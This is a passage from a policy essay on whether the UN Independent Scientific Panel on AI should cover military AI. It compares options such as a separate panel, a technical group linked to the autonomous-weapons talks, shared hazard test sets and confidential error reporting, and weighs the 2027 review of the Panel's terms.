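Carnegie and Carson's solution would be harder to apply to an AI assessment than to the IAEA. The Americans gave Blix secrets about another country, whereas a military AI body would mostly need states to report on themselves. A scientific panel also has no inspectors to send to check a tip, as the IAEA did. Its only product is a public report, so it would have to publish conclusions based on evidence readers could not see. Powerful states could also bias the findings by choosing which secrets to share, even if everything they shared was true.

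### Four proposals

Governments could add to these routes in several ways. The judgements in the table are estimates from how states have behaved so far.

| Proposal | Would rivals join? | What would they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate scientific panel on military AI | China perhaps; the United States and Russia probably not | What published research shows, including actual use in war |
| A technical body attached to the autonomous-weapons talks | Probably all of them, if each could block results | How to test and record human control, mainly in weapons |
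| An assessment of shared hazards that names no state | More likely than for a separate panel | How types of system fail in anyone's hands |
| Confidential submissions to a trusted secretariat | A few allies at first | Potentially the most, if the submissions were honest |

A separate panel on military AI would not affect the UN Panel's civilian work. The General Assembly would probably have enough votes to create it, as it did to pass the general resolution on military AI. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably be opposed again, and their militaries are among those readers would most want to know about. The panel could still write about those militaries from published sources.

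A panel's members might be in a more difficult position than their governments. Americans who have held security clearances must submit writing on related subjects for review before they publish it. China's revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets" that don't qualify as state secrets, so a Chinese scientist has reason to avoid writing about the army's software even when the sources are public. A panel that recruited people from both countries could find that they were the least able to discuss those countries' military AI.

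One way to make states more comfortable is to give them a formal role. Morse, Trager and Lall suggested this for the civilian Panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), before the Assembly settled the Panel's terms. Independent experts would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but rewriting a sentence would require the support of two-thirds of the council. The proposal was based on the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose councils of states oversee technical work.

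A dissenting footnote would suit a military chapter because a government could deny a finding about its army without stopping everyone else from reading it. The voting rule is riskier. If all 40 states vote, 27 must approve the report, so any 14 can block it. Fourteen governments would seldom agree to block a report over the effects of AI on farming, but a group of allies might do so over drones.

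States already attend a body whose results they can block, such as the consensus talks on autonomous weapons. They could attach a technical group to those talks, much as they attached the seismologists to the disarmament conference in 1976. The group could work out, for example, what a weapon should record so that an investigator can tell afterwards whether a person or a program chose the target, without having to settle which weapons are lawful. Bruun and colleagues list transparency and confidence-building measures among the 11 priorities that states named for future talks on military AI, so there is some demand for this. But the group would deal with weapons, so its work would mostly exclude the general-purpose models that armies use for intelligence and planning.

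An assessment of shared hazards would look at failures that could happen to any army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, complains in VOA's report that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says. The experiments with language models in simulated crises are a start, and a panel could commission better ones without asking any military which model it uses.

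Such a panel might do more good by publishing tests than results. It could release a set of ambiguous radar tracks and garbled intercepts, with the correct answers and a scoring method, and each army could privately run the set on its own software. Each would find out about its own faults without revealing its score to the other. Each would also know that its rival had been able to do the same, which matters if it fears the other side's accidents.

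Governments have tried to help enemies avoid accidents before. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described in a public speech how the United States protected its nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, partly for the benefit of Soviet listeners. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American nuclear assistance of this kind in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that simple safeguards are easy to share, while complex ones require engineers to work closely together, which reveals more than the giver wants. A test set would be easy to share because it is a file, but teaching officers when to distrust a program is closer to Ding's complex cases.

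The main objection to a hazards assessment is that no hazard affects all states equally. An army that depends heavily on one kind of image recognition has more to lose from a report on how that kind fails, and its enemies have more to gain. The panel could reduce this danger by waiting to publish until suppliers had repaired the fault, as researchers who find software vulnerabilities usually do, but an army may take years to install the repair.

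Confidential submissions could show how often systems in actual use are wrong, which none of the other proposals would do. Aviation offers a partial model. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it publishes anything and cannot punish the pilots.

But there are many thousands of pilots and few advanced militaries, so an average can reveal one military's figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two armies report error rates of 4% and 10% to a secretariat, which publishes only the average, 7%. The first army can double the average and subtract its own 4% to get its rival's exact figure. If three armies take part and two are allies, the allies can pool their figures and work out the third. The secretariat could publish a range or wait for more contributors, but the great powers would care much less about most of the additional armies.

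The secretariat would also have to decide whether to believe the reports it received. A pilot who reports a mistake gets some protection from punishment, which is a reason to be honest. A defence ministry that reported a low error rate could expect a better reputation whether or not the figure was true. To check the figure, the secretariat would need access to the tests themselves, which brings back the problem of letting outsiders into military laboratories.

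### The review of the Panel's terms

States can reconsider the military limit during the UN General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Under Resolution 79/325, the Assembly may then decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, as part of a review of the Global Digital Compact. Before that, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations between governments on priorities for AI governance to inform the review.

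The wording is less inviting than it first seems, because "continuation" could mean only that states keep the terms or let them lapse, and "may" does not require them to do either. This probably matters little in law, since the Assembly can change its own resolutions whenever a majority wants to. The paragraph mainly gives the Assembly a date and an occasion for doing so.

This is an awkward occasion for lifting a military limit. The Compact and the Dialogue share the Panel's limit, and the Dialogue's co-chairs would be running the consultations. A delegation that raised armed forces in the consultations could expect others to object that the subject was out of order. It would do better to make the proposal in the review itself or submit a separate resolution. But diplomats who handle digital policy are likely to attend the review, and they may have no instructions on military matters.

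### The case for lifting the limit

A government that wanted to widen the Panel's mandate could start by examining what excluding military AI has achieved. The exclusion did not persuade the United States to support the Panel's members, and China has apparently voted for talks on military AI in general. China also says that it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, Yeni Şafak reports, so it would be embarrassing for China to leave over a chapter on military AI. Russia is the only major power whose votes suggest that it cares about the exclusion.

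The limit also makes the experts' civilian work harder, because they have to stop partway through questions such as AI's role in making biological weapons. It keeps published crisis experiments out of their reports as well.

The United States and China can test each other's models, spy on each other and talk. India and Pakistan, which have no seat in Shenzhen, are also nuclear rivals, but neither has built a large public programme for testing the other's AI. Nor have most smaller states with a hostile neighbour. Many of these states will buy or download models made elsewhere, so general findings about how those models fail under pressure might be more useful to them than to either superpower.

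Judging by what Trump told NBC, even the US and Chinese governments could benefit from help with definitions. Independent scientists could explain what the experiments show about giving an officer ten seconds to approve a target rather than ten minutes. The two governments would still have to negotiate, but they would share a description of what "involved" can mean.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the limit can reply that the Panel is new and has already lost the support of one superpower. A wider mandate would add a military chapter based on sources every defence ministry already reads. But if it drove out Russia, or led China to discourage its scientists from taking part, every chapter would be weaker, including those on jobs, health and poorer countries' access to AI.

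Leaving out military AI may also protect the Panel's independence from governments. Governments might not accept findings about their own armies unless they could approve the text. They could demand line-by-line approval, as they have over summaries of climate science, or a council like the one Morse and colleagues proposed. Once states had that power, they could also use it on the chapters about surveillance and human rights.

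If the Panel's terms are reopened for one change, states can propose others. Some states want the Panel to address human rights less, some want it to cover technology sharing more, and the United States has said it wants no such body. After the divided vote on Russia's draft, which dealt only with civilian AI, a supporter of the Panel might reasonably prefer to renew its terms unchanged.

Widening the mandate would also be difficult in practice, because the Assembly chose the present members for a civilian one. If the Assembly widened it during the 2027 session, the members would have to write about targeting and command themselves until their terms end in early 2029, or rely on outside experts, whom the resolution lets them consult informally. States that want a scientific account of military AI could instead build one around the separate exchanges in Geneva, where delegates expect to discuss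 armed forces.

The Panel could meanwhile cover more without any change to its terms. A thematic brief on how people use AI advice when time is short and the information is false could draw on hospitals, power grids and air traffic control, without mentioning military use. Military officers could apply most of it to their own work. A government might object that the brief was really about military use, but it would then have to justify opposing research on civilian settings such as emergency rooms.
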